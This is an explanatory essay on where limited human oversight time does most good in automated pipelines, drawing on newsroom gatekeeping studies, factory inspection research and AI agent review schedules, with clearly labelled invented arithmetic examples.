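# Where in an automated pipeline human oversight buys the most safety: evidence from newsrooms and AI agents

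## Selection, editing and correction in a newsroom and in an AI agent pipeline

An automated pipeline is software that turns source material into a published text or a completed action through a fixed or flexible sequence of steps. Human oversight is the work people do to prevent, catch or repair the software's errors. Some pipelines are simple, like a program that turns a company's earnings figures into a short news story. Others run on an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as search, code or publishing software. Newspapers divided the same sort of work among people long before computers, and social scientists have studied how they do it since the middle of the twentieth century.

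Suppose one person has an hour a day to oversee a pipeline that produces far more than anyone could read in that time. That person could choose which sources the software may use, read some of the output before it goes out, or handle complaints and correct errors afterward. Time spent on one task is unavailable for the others, so the practical problem is how to divide the hour.

### One story and one agent task

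*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964) introduces its case study of a single wire editor, "Mr. Gates", with the example of a Senate hearing on a bill for federal aid to education. Reporters in the room decide whether the hearing is a story. Their copy goes to a rewrite man, then a bureau chief, then the regional editors of a press association, and any of them can drop it. The wire editor of a small-city paper then decides whether to use it, and if he does, he edits the copy and writes the headline. People read the story the next morning. If it gets a senator's position wrong, someone may call the paper, which may print a correction.

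A person can act on that story in three places. Selection is deciding which sources, stories or tasks enter the pipeline. Editing is checking and changing the product before release. Post-publication correction is finding and repairing an error after release. Selection and editing happen at gates, which are points in a pipeline where a person or a rule can let an item through, change it or stop it. Correction happens after the item has passed the last gate. Real jobs often combine these stages (the wire editor selects and edits at the same desk, often in the same minute), but separating them helps in working out what a given check could have caught.

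Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to answer tenants' letters, and a tenant asks how much notice she has to give before moving out. The agent opens the tenancy agreement and the association's policy file, drafts a reply and sends it. Staff had their first chance to act when they chose which files the agent may open and wrote its instructions. They may get another during the run if the agent shows an approval prompt, which asks for a person's permission before a step such as opening the tenant's payment record. Someone may read the draft before it is sent, and if the reply was wrong, someone may find out and send a correction.

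| Where a person acts | Newsroom | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choosing sources and stories | Choosing documents, tools, tasks and instructions |
| Editing, during the work | An editor's yes or no to a reporter's next step | Answering an approval prompt |
| Editing, before release | Copy-editing, headline, placement | Reading the draft or the proposed action |
| Correction | Printing a correction, withdrawing the article | Undoing the action, or repairing what it caused |

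The two pipelines match closely, except that a newspaper story has one fairly clear moment of release and an agent can have many in a single run. Each step that changes something outside the pipeline, such as a payment, a deleted file or a booking, takes effect when the agent takes it. An approval prompt halfway through a task may therefore be the last check on a particular action, even though the agent has yet to write its final reply.

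### Channels, gates and gatekeepers

The vocabulary of gates comes from a study of why families eat what they eat. In May and June 1942, field staff from the State University of Iowa interviewed housewives in a midwestern town of about 60,000 people. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin set out the analysis in a 1943 essay that appears in *Field Theory in Social Science*. He observed that most food that reaches the table is eaten by someone in the family, so what people eat depends largely on how food gets there. Food moves step by step through channels such as buying or gardening. At certain points in a channel there is a gate, governed either by impartial rules or by a gatekeeper who decides what is "in" or "out". Anyone who wants to change what families eat must first find out who the gatekeepers are. In this town, the wife was the gatekeeper for every channel, though she shared control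 of the garden with her husband.

Several details of the scheme also apply to software. A list of approved websites is a gate that runs on a rule, so nobody needs to be present when it operates. People exercise their judgment when they write the list. Lewin also warned that understanding the effects of closing a channel requires knowing where the traffic goes instead. For example, when cooking at home becomes difficult, people may eat out more. Similarly, an agent that cannot open one document may find a less reliable version of the same claim elsewhere.

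In Lewin's example, the price of expensive meat discourages a housewife from buying it, but once she has paid, the same price makes her determined not to waste it. Lewin thought a similar reversal occurred with news items travelling through a group, and with universities, which may be strict about admitting students and then do everything to help them along. He argued this from examples and did not measure it. If he was right, selection also affects the later gates, because the trouble someone took to approve material creates pressure to let it through.

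By the late 1960s, researchers already disagreed about which gate matters most. *Gatekeeping Relationships in Air Force Internal Newspapers* (Crockett, 1976) describes how Abraham Bass criticised studies of wire editors in 1969, arguing that the wire editor was not the "key decision-maker". Bass divided the flow of news into gathering and processing, and argued that the gatherers made the significant decisions. Processors can only work on what gatherers bring in. Crockett thought Bass was at least partly right, because other research had found that wire editors relied heavily on cues from the wire services. White had already said in 1964 that he knew about the other gatekeepers and had chosen the wire editor because that role was easier to study.

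Bass's argument is about which events become news. It would seem to imply that an overseer's hour is best spent at the front of the pipeline, where gatherers have great power over the choice of subject. But we can infer little from that power about where a wrong date in a story comes from.

Dimmick (1974), in *The Gate-Keeper*, put a similar division into mathematical form, which makes it easier to see what follows from it. Let E be the set of events in the world, X the set of items that reach the newsroom (reporters' copy, unedited film) and Y the set of stories that it publishes. Two mappings connect them:

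- I: E → X, the sensing process, which identifies the input
- V: X → Y, the valuation process, which defines the output

Y has fewer elements than X because time and space are limited. The second mapping works only on X, so it cannot recover an event that the first one missed, however carefully it is done. Dimmick quotes the NBC newsman Frank McGee, who often wondered what crucial things were happening on a given day "of which we know nothing". Likewise, in the tenant's case, if the policy file lacks this year's amendment, the draft reply will match every document on the reviewer's screen, and only a reviewer who happens to know about the amendment will notice the error.

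Dimmick also described how journalists cope with not knowing what belongs in X. They borrow someone else's list, such as the Associated Press's schedule of stories or the front page of the *New York Times*. This saves a lot of work, but several newsrooms can then share the same gap. A team that copies another team's list of approved sources takes on the same risk.

In Dimmick's model, V is the selection of items in X that go through to Y. An AI system that drafts a reply writes new sentences instead of selecting from its documents, and those sentences, like a reporter's, can contain something that was nowhere in X. A theory of who lets what through needs to be widened to cover such errors.

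Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos widened the definition of gatekeeping in their 2009 book *Gatekeeping Theory* to include writing, editing, positioning, scheduling and repeating as well as selecting. Crockett quotes Donohue and colleagues, who had already listed shaping, display, timing and withholding in 1972. Under the wider definition, a gate also controls how and when an item is presented. This matters because an item that deserves its place can still do damage if the headline misleads or if the correct reply reaches the tenant a week after her deadline. Neither list includes correction. Gatekeeping theory deals mainly with how information becomes news, and covers much less of what an organisation does when it discovers that the news was wrong.

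### What newsrooms have handed to software

For *Rationalisation of the news*, Simon (2025) interviewed 143 people at 34 leading publishers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and sorted their accounts using a five-stage model of news production: access to information, selection, processing, distribution and interpretation by the audience. Simon found that by the early 2020s publishers were using AI throughout this process, though some used it much more than others. Until late 2022, AI was more prominent on the business side, in tasks such as deciding which visitors should see a paywall. Generative AI, which produces text or images, then made it easier to use AI in reporting and writing.

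One American organisation trained a neural network to find laws hidden inside congressional bills. The network found them efficiently, but a reporter then had to cover them, so automating an early stage of the pipeline created new work at a later one. A British journalist described how their newsroom uses machine translation. The gist is good enough while reporting, but someone who speaks the language checks anything meant for publication. The human check there depends mainly on how the text will be used, rather than on the quality of the translation software.

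Placement is also a gatekeeping decision, but the evidence on who controls it is less clear. Interviewees said that AI-informed recommendations improved click-through rates by 10–30% over recommendations by human editors. They also said that editors would continue to decide what leads the page. Simon treated the second statement with some caution, since people inside a newsroom may not see, or may not disclose, how much automated recommendation influences such decisions. *The Evolving Role of Journalists as Gatekeepers*, a 2026 handbook chapter, makes the stronger claim that algorithms now often determine where information goes within newsrooms, and notes that their long-term effects are still understudied.

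Simon's interviewees reported savings, most clearly in transcription and translation, but Simon adds that these can disappear when a person has to check the output laboriously because nobody can fully trust it. The study does not establish how often this happens. It relies on people's accounts of their own work and leaves out local newspapers, and 121 of the 143 interviews took place before the end of 2022. It shows where newsrooms use the software but was not designed to measure how well the checks around it work.

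### Input-only curation

In input-only curation, people choose what goes into the pipeline and nobody reviews what comes out. This saves time because one decision to approve a document covers every reply that draws on it, whereas reviewing output takes time for each reply. Lewin could work backwards from the dinner table because most of the food that reached it was eaten. Input-only curation relies on a comparable assumption, that good material going in produces good text coming out.

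Whether that holds depends on where errors come from. Suppose the policy file gives last year's notice period and the agent copies it faithfully. A curator who had looked into the file's provenance (where a piece of material came from and who made it) could have stopped this error, but someone comparing the draft with the file would miss it because the two agree. Now suppose the file is right, and the agent writes "two weeks" where the file has "two months", or tells the tenant about a right of appeal that no document mentions. The invented right of appeal is a hallucination, false content that an AI system produces and presents as fact. Someone comparing the draft with the file could find both mistakes, but a curator examining only the file would find neither.

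Selection may well prevent some later errors, since an agent is less likely to go wrong while writing if its instructions are clear and its documents don't contradict one another. We can only find out by testing how many errors good sources prevent.

A reviewer can miss an error even when it is visible. A check's detection rate is the share of the errors present at that check that it catches, and having a human reviewer does not guarantee a high rate. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A tired clerk approving the fortieth polite, well-formatted letter of the morning may catch few errors, even though the approval is formally a check.

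The hour should improve safety, which here means reducing the harm from errors, with each error weighted by how bad it is and how far anyone can reverse it. A misspelled name in the tenant's letter is trivial. A wrong notice period is serious, but a second letter sent the same afternoon repairs it almost completely. A correction sent a month later, when she has given up the flat and someone else has moved in, repairs very little. Dimmick noticed that editors cannot always rank two stories when one is more timely and the other closer to home. Errors can be hard to rank for the same reason, since a grave mistake that staff can undo may be better or worse than a modest one that is permanent. No neutral method can settle this, so whoever sets up the checks has to decide how much permanence counts.

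Organisations have long made rough decisions about where to focus senior people's attention. Crockett surveyed commanders, information officers and editors at US Air Force units that published their own newspapers, and found that editors normally made most decisions about content, while commanders normally made those about accidents, crimes and other crises. The commanders' time went to the few items where a mistake would do the most harm. Catching one wrong notice period does more for safety than catching forty harmless slips.

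## A calculation of what a check at each stage can remove

How much harm a check removes depends on how many errors reach it, how much damage each would do, and what share of them the check catches. For errors of type i, let r_i be the number that arise, h_i the harm each one does if nobody stops it, and d_ij the detection rate of check j. If errors of type i arise after check j, then d_ij is zero. The harm that remains after all the checks is

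H = Σ_i r_i × h_i × Π_j (1 − d_ij)

A check that catches a share d of the errors that reach it lets through 1 − d of them. Multiplying the 1 − d values for all the checks gives the share of errors that gets past every one. For example, if the first check catches 50% of some type of error and the second catches 60% of those that reach it, 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, get past both.

In an invented example, software writes 1,000 articles in a month. Bad sources cause 20 errors, the drafting step adds 60, and the publishing step, which attaches the headline and the photograph, adds 10. No article has more than one error, and every error does one unit of harm. An editor who vets the sources catches 80% of the source errors. An editor who reads each article before the publishing step catches 60% of the drafting errors but only 25% of the source errors, because a draft that accurately repeats a bad source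 looks fine.

| Where the error arises | Errors | Left after input check only | Left after review only | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 20 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Drafting | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Publishing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 74 | 49 | 37 |

Alone, the input check removes 16 errors and the review removes 41. Together they remove 53 rather than 57, because the reviewer would also have caught four of the source errors that the input check removes.

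Review removes more errors than the input check only because it catches drafting errors. If there are D drafting errors, review removes 5 + 0.6D errors in total, so the input check removes more when D is below about 18. With all 60 drafting errors present, the input check removes more if the reviewer catches less than about 18% of them. Either could happen, since a program that inserts figures into fixed sentences may make few drafting errors, and a reviewer in a hurry may catch few.

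Good sources may also prevent some drafting errors, an effect the formula leaves out. To match the 41 errors that the review removes, vetting the sources would have to prevent 25 of the 60 drafting errors, about 42%, on top of the 16 source errors it removes directly.

### Time, delay and fallible reviewers

The calculation so far has ignored the time each check takes. Suppose the 1,000 articles draw on 50 sources, and each source takes 12 minutes to vet while each article takes three minutes to read. Vetting then takes 10 hours and removes 1.6 errors an hour, while reading takes 50 hours and removes about 0.8 an hour. The input check therefore removes more errors per hour, unless the editor can read an article in about a minute and a half.

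But after 10 hours all 50 sources have been vetted and 74 errors remain. Any further time has to go to reading articles, which then removes about 0.7 errors an hour. Someone with 20 hours a month (roughly an hour each working day) would do best to spend 10 on vetting sources and 10 on reading 200 of the articles. If the same sources are used the following month, most of the vetting is already done and those hours can go to reading.

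Correction has a different weakness, since some of the harm happens before it. If staff find a share c of the released errors, and a share f of the harm has happened by then, correction multiplies the harm left after the earlier checks by 1 − c(1 − f). If they find half the errors after 80% of the harm has happened, they remove only 10% of the harm, or 3.7 of the 37 units left after both earlier checks. If they find the same half after only 20% of the harm, they remove 14.8 units. The 50% is invented, like the other figures here, but researchers have measured the real share by auditing published news. Correction is the only one of the three checks that can catch the 10 publishing errors.

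When nobody can undo an action and its whole effect is immediate, f equals 1 and correction removes nothing. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them end in something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If drafting errors fall evenly, three of the 60 are in those tasks. Assume each of the three does 20 units of harm. A reviewer who reads only those 50 tasks spends two and a half hours and removes 0.6 × 3 × 20 = 36 units, the same amount of harm from drafting errors that 50 hours of reading removed from the articles. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends putting human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. The arithmetic supports this if someone can identify the irreversible tasks in advance.

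A check can also stop good work. If the reviewer wrongly holds back 5% of the 920 articles that arrive without an error, review delays 46 good articles while removing 41 errors. If each delay does a tenth of a unit of harm, the total is 4.6 units, and review still does much better than an input check that never rejects a good source. If each delay does more than about half a unit of harm, review does worse. Real input checks do reject good sources, though, and each wrongful rejection may block every article that would have used that source. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006), in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies*, found that papers on factory inspection often leave out missed errors, wrongful rejections, or both.

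A second reviewer removes fewer errors when there are some that neither reviewer can recognise. If the second catches 60% of the 24 drafting errors that the first missed, fewer than 10 remain. But suppose neither can recognise 18 of the original 60 errors, perhaps because both rely on the same out-of-date reference book. Each reviewer working alone still catches 36 of the 60, or 60%, but the second now has only six recognisable errors left to find and catches about five. The second reading takes just as long but removes about a third as many errors as in the first case.

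*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a related limit for repeated runs of an AI system from the same starting point. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, no number of runs gives more information than 1/ρ independent runs. At a correlation of 0.25, a hundred runs give no more information than four independent ones. The theorem is about repeated samples, so it applies to reviewers only by analogy, but it's a reason for caution about adding more copies of the same checker.

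A second reviewer may detect faults less well than the first, even if the two have different blind spots. *The Two-Inspector Problem*, a study of re-inspection in industry, describes a "fault rate effect", in which detection falls at each successive inspection. Earlier inspectors have removed many of the faults, and people seem to find a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. A good input check could likewise make the next reviewer less likely to catch the errors that remain.

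Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as volume rises. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, note that long inspection times strain capacity and may increase inspection errors. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, makes a similar point about approval requests that come too often or under time pressure. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of drafting errors when reading 500 articles and 25% when reading all 1,000. The reviewer would catch 18 of the 30 errors in half the articles, but only 15 of the 60 in the full set. Doubling the load reduces the number of errors caught whenever it cuts the detection rate by more than half. Real rates have to come from experiments on people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), for instance, participants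 missed small but consequential errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

### Where factories put their inspectors

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to study how to run factories and similar systems, have worked on this problem since the 1960s. A product passes through a series of stages, any of which may introduce a defect, and the manager has to decide where to inspect. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, proved that the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none at each possible point, an "extreme-point solution". The intuition is that items in a batch look alike until someone inspects them, and each costs the same to inspect. If inspecting the first one saves more than it costs, so does inspecting the last.

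The proof needs strong assumptions, which Mandroli and colleagues list: inspectors never make mistakes, there is one type of defect with a constant rate at each stage, and the factory scraps every defective item. In 1966, *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* by Leon White (a management researcher, not the White who studied "Mr. Gates") extended the result, under certain conditions, to factories that replace defective items.

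The all-or-nothing rule is easy to misapply to articles or agent tasks. An editor often knows beforehand that a story accusing someone of a crime carries more risk than a football result. These are two separate batches, and it may be sensible to read all of the first and none of the second. The rule also assumes that inspection costs rise in proportion to the number of items, which isn't true if reviewers get worse as they tire.

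Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, applied the theory to a 48-stage assembly line. Each stage gives 5% of items a repairable defect and ruins another 2%. A defective item that leaves the factory costs $20. Trippi treated every stretch of line between two inspections as a road whose length is the total cost of inspection, repair, scrap and wasted work. The cheapest inspection plan is then the shortest route from one end of the line to the other.

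| Inspection points | Cost per batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | $19,386 |
| End only | $4,548 |
| End and one near the middle | $3,775 |
| Four, the optimum | $3,580 |
| Ten | $3,740 |

A single inspection at the end achieves about 94% of the possible saving. The number and placement of additional inspections matter much less. Ten inspection points cost only 4% more than four, and with six points, moving them a few stages either way changed the total cost by less than 0.1%. In this example, having a few too many inspection points cost less than having too few.

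An extra inspection earlier in the line saves the work that later stages would waste on items already ruined, but the factory must pay for the extra station, any additional inspecting, and repairs to items that a later stage then ruins. Trippi also showed that inspecting only at the end is best if these costs exceed the saving at every earlier point. This assumes that the best plan includes a final inspection, which Trippi expected of most real factories. When Trippi made each stage more expensive than the last, so that there was more work to waste, the optimum rose from four inspection points to 18, most of them in the second half of the line.

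This favours late review in AI pipelines. If the software can produce another draft cheaply, discarding a finished one wastes very little, and the factory's main reason for inspecting early mostly disappears. Late review still wastes the reviewer's time when a bad source has already spoiled the draft.

However, Trippi assumes that inspectors are perfect and can still see every defect at the end of the line. Trippi recognised that real defects can become impossible to test for, as when a stage adds an outer casing to an assembly. Similarly, a fluent article makes a bad source harder to detect. In the invented example, the detection rate for source errors drops from 80% at the input to 25% in the finished article. This drop is the best argument for keeping some inspection at the front even when drafts cost little to produce. Emadi describes the opposite case. Some components can be tested only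 after assembly, and a step in a proof that looks irregular may turn out to be valid in context. Such cases require inspection at the end, whatever it costs.

Later researchers allowed for inspectors' mistakes and got less simple results. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, by Eppen and Hurst (1974), found that the best policy at a stage usually, but not always, divides cases into one "inspect" region and one "do not inspect" region. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, by Ballou and Pazer (1982), distinguished inspectors whose error rates are known and constant from inspectors whose performance varies unpredictably. Human reviewers probably often belong in the second group.

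Mandroli and colleagues extended Raz's 1986 survey of the field to the early 2000s. More than half of the 58 inspection papers they classified still assumed that inspectors never err. Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, experimentally tested five rules of thumb that managers use and found that for several, the condition supposed to explain why the rule worked had no association with how well it did. Trippi warned that few factories know the defect rate at each stage, and that measuring it may change how people on the line behave. A newsroom that tries to estimate r_i and d_ij will face the same problems.

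### Checks that steer later work

An inspector in these models removes bad items but doesn't change the process that produced them. Mandroli and colleagues stress this limitation and describe separate research on placing sensors so that engineers can find the cause of defects. Emadi's main theorem is about finding causes from the end result alone. Information about an early step fades exponentially as later steps blur it. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers, final testing is enough to trace faults if each stage preserves 90% of the signal, but at 85% the factory needs at least one intermediate checkpoint. A newsroom may therefore want to check intermediate steps occasionally to learn where its errors start, even if reading finished articles catches more of them.

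Reviewing an agent partway through a task can also improve what it does next. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) worked out when to schedule a fixed number of reviews. In their model, an agent builds something in T steps without knowing exactly what the person wants. It drifts further from the person's intention the longer it works alone, and each review corrects the work so far and guides the rest. They choose the schedule that minimises the expected error in the final product plus the cost of the reviews.

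If a review takes the same effort at any stage, the best schedule spaces reviews almost evenly. But a reviewer usually has to read everything written so far, so late reviews take longer. Luo and Ding proved that when effort rises this way, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work proceeds. If effort rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start. The theorem doesn't determine the gap after the last review, and Luo and Ding suggest that in practice people may want to put a review at the end.

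The test used two 10-step tasks with three reviews, and AI models stood in for the human reviewer and the judge. For 10 web pages, reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6 gave an average quality of 7.7 out of 10, while reviews after steps 7, 8 and 9 gave 6.6 and required more than twice as much inspection. With no review, the score was 4.4. For the literature sections of 40 research papers, timing hardly affected quality, and all five schedules scored between 4.9 and 5.1. Late reviews still required reading about three and a half times as much text as the earliest ones.

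The web-page result is some evidence that early guidance prevents later errors, an effect the formula at the start of this section can represent only by lowering r_i. But the result concerns misunderstandings about what the person wants. An agent that knows exactly what the tenant asked can still write "two weeks" for "two months" in the last line, and a review at step 3 will not catch that.

### Do late fixes always cost more?

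Software engineers also have an argument for checking early. In work from 1976 onwards, Barry Boehm reported that the longer an error stays in a software project, the more it costs to fix. The best-known chart, from a 1981 book, shows the cost of fixing a mistake in a large project's requirements rising about a hundredfold before delivery. This is plausible, because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that also need changing. If the same held for every pipeline, the cost of repair would matter more than h_i, and the overseer's hour would be best spent at the start.

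In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the evidence that errors cost more to fix later. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, and they found only nine sources based on real project data. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had reported that errors cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but had not published the underlying data. Boehm's own figures showed costs rising less steeply for small projects.

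They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged more than 47,000 defects and the time they spent on them. The median time to fix a requirements error was 13 minutes at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing, one of the last phases. For coding errors, the median rose from 10 minutes in code review to 16 in acceptance testing. The increase was larger for slow fixes. For requirements errors, the 90th percentile tripled from 42 minutes to 126. But almost none of the increases were statistically significant, and the largest increase in median time was about threefold.

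This is good evidence against a universal law but weaker evidence about any particular pipeline, because most of the projects were small and short, and all used the same disciplined method, which includes frequent reviews. The data suggest that moving a check from an early step to a later one need not make repairs take much longer, as long as the check still happens before release. They end before delivery, so they cannot show what happens when an error reaches the public. They also measure developers' minutes rather than harm to users. A second letter to the tenant takes the same few minutes to write whether it goes out that afternoon or a month later, even though the longer delay could do the tenant more harm.

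Boehm's explanation does apply when one mistake spreads into many products. If two unreliable sources cause all 20 source errors in the invented example, an editor checking the input only has to reject those two sources, but an editor who discovers the problem after release has to correct 20 articles.

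## Field studies of editors choosing stories from the wire

In the invented example, an editor vetting sources catches 80% of the errors in them. A real editor could manage that only by looking for errors. The fullest record of what editors look for comes from studies of wire editors, who picked a local newspaper's national and international stories from the copy that news agencies sent by wire. Researchers recorded which stories the editors took and which they threw away, and in one case an editor wrote down why. None of the researchers in these studies planted false stories or counted the ones that got through, so their work gives no detection rate.

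### One editor's reasons

"Mr. Gates", the editor White studied, had about 25 years' experience and worked for a morning paper with a circulation of roughly 30,000. He received copy from the Associated Press (AP), United Press and International News Service. For a week in February 1949, he put rejected copy in a box instead of throwing it away. At one o'clock each morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the box and wrote on each piece why he had rejected it, if he could remember. He used 1,297 of the roughly 12,400 column inches that came in that week.

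White counted 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories. In 423 cases, Mr. Gates thought the event was not worth reporting. In the other 910, he was choosing among reports he might otherwise have used.

| Reason for rejecting the copy | Times given |
|---|---|
| No space, or would use if there were space | 640 |
| Waiting for a later or fuller story | 172 |
| Not interesting | 104 |
| Dull, vague or slow | 80 |
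| Too far away or too regional | 76 |
| "No good", "slop" or "B.S." | 67 |
| Too much on the subject already | 62 |
| Trivial | 55 |
| Never use this | 23 |
| Used another agency's version | 20 |
| "Propaganda", "too Red" or "sour grapes" | 18 |
| Other | 16 |

None of the notes describes a report as false. The closest are "waiting for later information" (48), "too vague" (26), "B.S." (18) and "propaganda" (16). Together these make up only 8% of the total, and probably not all of them expressed doubts about the facts.

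The notes are incomplete because Mr. Gates wrote them from memory and the box held only rejected copy. If he corrected a mistake in a story he printed, the notes would not show it. The agencies may also have sent him very few false stories. But when White asked about his standards, he named "clarity, conciseness and angle". When the agencies offered competing versions of a story, he nearly always chose an easier, more interpretive one over the one full of figures. That may have suited his readers, but figures are often the easiest part of a story to check.

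One of the stories he rejected concerned the trial in Hungary of Cardinal Mindszenty, which took up about half of the human-interest space on Mr. Gates's pages on February 9. An American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, complained that the news agencies were not naming the sources for their daily trial reports and that American correspondents in Hungary were working under restrictions. Mr. Gates received the complaint from all three agencies in one evening and rejected it each time, twice as propaganda. White thought he resented the criticism of the agencies. Mr. Gates had also admitted a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". Whatever his motive, he rejected the complaint as a bad news item, although it was also a warning about the sourcing of a story he was running heavily.

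White concluded that news selection was highly subjective. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, pointed out that most of the 423 rejections were about style. They argued that White had overstated the editor's power, because much of the editor's job was choosing between nearly identical agency stories. They also learned from White that Mr. Gates taught journalism part-time for him, so White knew his only subject.

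Paul Snider repeated the study with the same editor in October 1966. According to Spetz (1967), in *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates*, a digest for Sweden's psychological-defence board, Mr. Gates was then 63 and had only AP to choose from. He received 1,971 column inches in five days and used 631, or 32%. Lack of space was still his most common reason for rejecting a story, at 18%, and various forms of waiting together accounted for the same share. He still chose what he liked and what he thought readers wanted. But with two fewer suppliers, he could no longer compare accounts of an event and pick the best-written one, so he sometimes had to rework the copy himself. This moved some of his work from selection to editing. There is no sign in the 1949 notes that he had compared accounts to check facts.

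### Sixteen editors with one supplier

In *Across the Desk*, Gieber (1956) studied the wire editors of 16 afternoon dailies in Wisconsin, all of which took only AP copy. He interviewed the editors, watched them work, gave them a mock wire file and compared what AP sent with what they printed. Together the papers used 51% of the items, and individual papers used between 37% and 69%.

All 16 editors said they depended to varying degrees on AP for accurate copy. They scanned stories under pressure, and most admitted mistakes were likely. Eleven did little copyreading, which is close reading to catch errors. Of the other five, only one said he still read for "more than errors". Editing mostly meant cutting paragraphs from the bottom until a story fitted. Fifteen knew about politics only from what they read, and admitted they could not judge whether AP covered it adequately. Gieber described the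 wire editor as passive.

Gieber also compared what the editors printed with their own rules. Most said they worked for "family" newspapers, which had a policy against sensational or salacious crime stories, but such copy often got into the paper because the editors had no time to police it. Salacious material is much easier to recognise than a wrong figure, so editors who were too busy to keep it out were probably no better at stopping errors they weren't looking for.

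Convenience also influenced their choices. Dimmick cites a 1966 study by B. H. Liebes in which a quarter of wire editors admitted that the agencies' "budgets", their daily lists of top stories, were decisive. Liebes also found that newspapers ran AP stories more often, even though some editors preferred its rival, because AP's typesetting tape had fewer typing errors to fix. The cleaner tape was no evidence that the stories were true.

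The choice that mattered most for the Wisconsin papers' accuracy was probably to subscribe to AP, and they had made it long before the day's copy arrived. It may have been a very good choice, but afterward the arrangement came close to input-only curation. Each paper trusted its supplier, and its wire editor took a quick look at what came in and passed half of it.

### The mix supplied and the mix printed

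Editors had less control over the paper's subject matter than White's account suggests. McCombs and Shaw (1976), in *Structuring the "Unseen Environment"*, used the Mr. Gates studies to rank news topics by how much the agencies supplied and by how much Mr. Gates used. The rank correlation between the two was .64 for 1949 and .80 for 1966, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, say these correlations cover seven topics, although the 13 topics in White's and Snider's tables give the same figures.

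Mr. Gates favored some kinds of news over others. In 1949 he printed 31% of the science copy he received, measured by length, and only 8% of the crime copy. But in both studies he said he did not try to fill quotas for different kinds of news, so he seems to have followed the agencies' mix without meaning to.

In 1965, David Gold and Jerry Simmons found an even closer match among 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single AP circuit. They ranked 13 topics by their share of the wire and by their share of each paper's wire news. The coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the rankings agree completely, was .915. Gold and Simmons suggested that the editors might either share AP's judgement of what mattered or be accepting its emphasis "more or less uncritically".

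Editors can run a similar mix of topics without running the same stories. Guido Stempel compared six small Michigan dailies in 1959 and found that only eight of 764 wire stories appeared in all six. *Stamping Out Automatons; Gatekeeping* (Paulsell and Carlson, 1986) reviews Stempel's later study of nine national news outlets, which largely agreed on the mix of topics but disagreed substantially on which stories to run. Editors were therefore making real choices about individual stories. Such choices could in principle keep a false story out, but Mr. Gates's notes suggest that he mostly chose on other grounds.

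### An experiment with two wire files

Whitney and Becker considered two reasons why the mix of stories newspapers print might match the mix agencies send. The first was that agencies might send lighter stories early, while there is still room, and editors may not undo a choice when something better arrives. Whitney had seen several such cases in a large radio newsroom. The second, which they thought more plausible, was that agency and newspaper editors have the same news values.

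In May 1979, researchers asked every editor who regularly chose wire news at the daily papers and main commercial television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, to take part in an experiment. Of the 52 they identified, 46 agreed. Each editor received two files of 98 cards, about as many items as AP sent in a typical morning or evening cycle, and had to pick 21 stories from each file. Each card carried what the researchers said was the opening paragraph of a wire story.

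One file had roughly the usual mix of topics, based on Snider's findings, ranging from five labour stories to 24 international ones. The other had 14 stories on each of seven topics. Five journalism staff at Ohio State University had rated every story for newsworthiness, and the researchers used the ratings to make each topic about equally newsworthy in the two files. About half the editors started with each file, and the order made no significant difference.

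Whitney and Becker set out three possible results in advance. If editors let the supplier decide the mix, they should spread their picks from the equal file about equally. If they share the agencies' values, their picks should recreate the usual mix. If their picks match neither pattern, they probably use the supplier's proportions as a guide only when those proportions look normal.

| Topic | Usual file: supplied | Usual file: picked | Equal file: supplied | Equal file: picked |
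|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Crime and vice | 11.2% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| National | 16.3% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Political | 21.4% | 21.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| International | 24.5% | 13.4% | 14.3% | 8.7% |

In the usual file, the correlation between the number of stories supplied on a topic and the number picked was .71. This correlation can't be calculated for the equal file, because it supplied the same number of stories on every topic, but the picks were clearly uneven. They did not reproduce the usual mix either, as their correlation with the usual proportions was −.41. With only seven topics, that is not statistically different from zero.

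This counts against the idea that editors have internalized the agencies' preferred mix. Whitney and Becker went further and concluded that newsrooms uncritically accept the mix of news that the agencies routinely send. By their own scheme, however, editors who only followed the supply would have picked about three stories on each topic from the equal file, and these editors picked more than twice as many national stories as international ones. The results fit better with the third possibility, that editors follow the feed when it looks normal and otherwise fall back on their own preferences. The editors also agreed less about individual stories in the equal file, where only seven were picked by at least half of them, compared with 24 in the usual file.

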